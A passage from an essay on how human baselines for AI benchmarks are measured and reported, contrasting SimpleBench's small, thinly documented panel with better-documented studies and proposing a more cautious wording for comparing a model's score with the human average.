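Intuition is a poor guide to how far below the panel's average ordinary adults would score. In 2024 Philip, SimpleBench's creator, wrote that English-speaking people "can score 90%+", which may be true of the best of them but is higher than the panel's average. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) also used a mix of easy and trick questions. The expected human score was around 90%, but the 87 people who finished averaged 70.1%. The questions were different, so that figure can't replace SimpleBench's, but it is a good reason to test ordinary adults rather than assume how they would do.

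A small baseline can still be well documented. *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, had 18 participants who answered seven questions each and got 73% right overall. The paper reports that they came from Mechanical Turk and earned $24 an hour, and it describes their education and familiarity with logic. It goes too far in treating this varied group as representative of the average human, since the group can still have the wrong proportions of people from each background. These details let readers judge the sample for themselves, which they can't do for SimpleBench.

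A defensible version of the crossed-out sentence for SimpleBench would be "Claude Fable scored 81.9%, which is too close to the 83.7% average of nine native English speakers to tell which did better."
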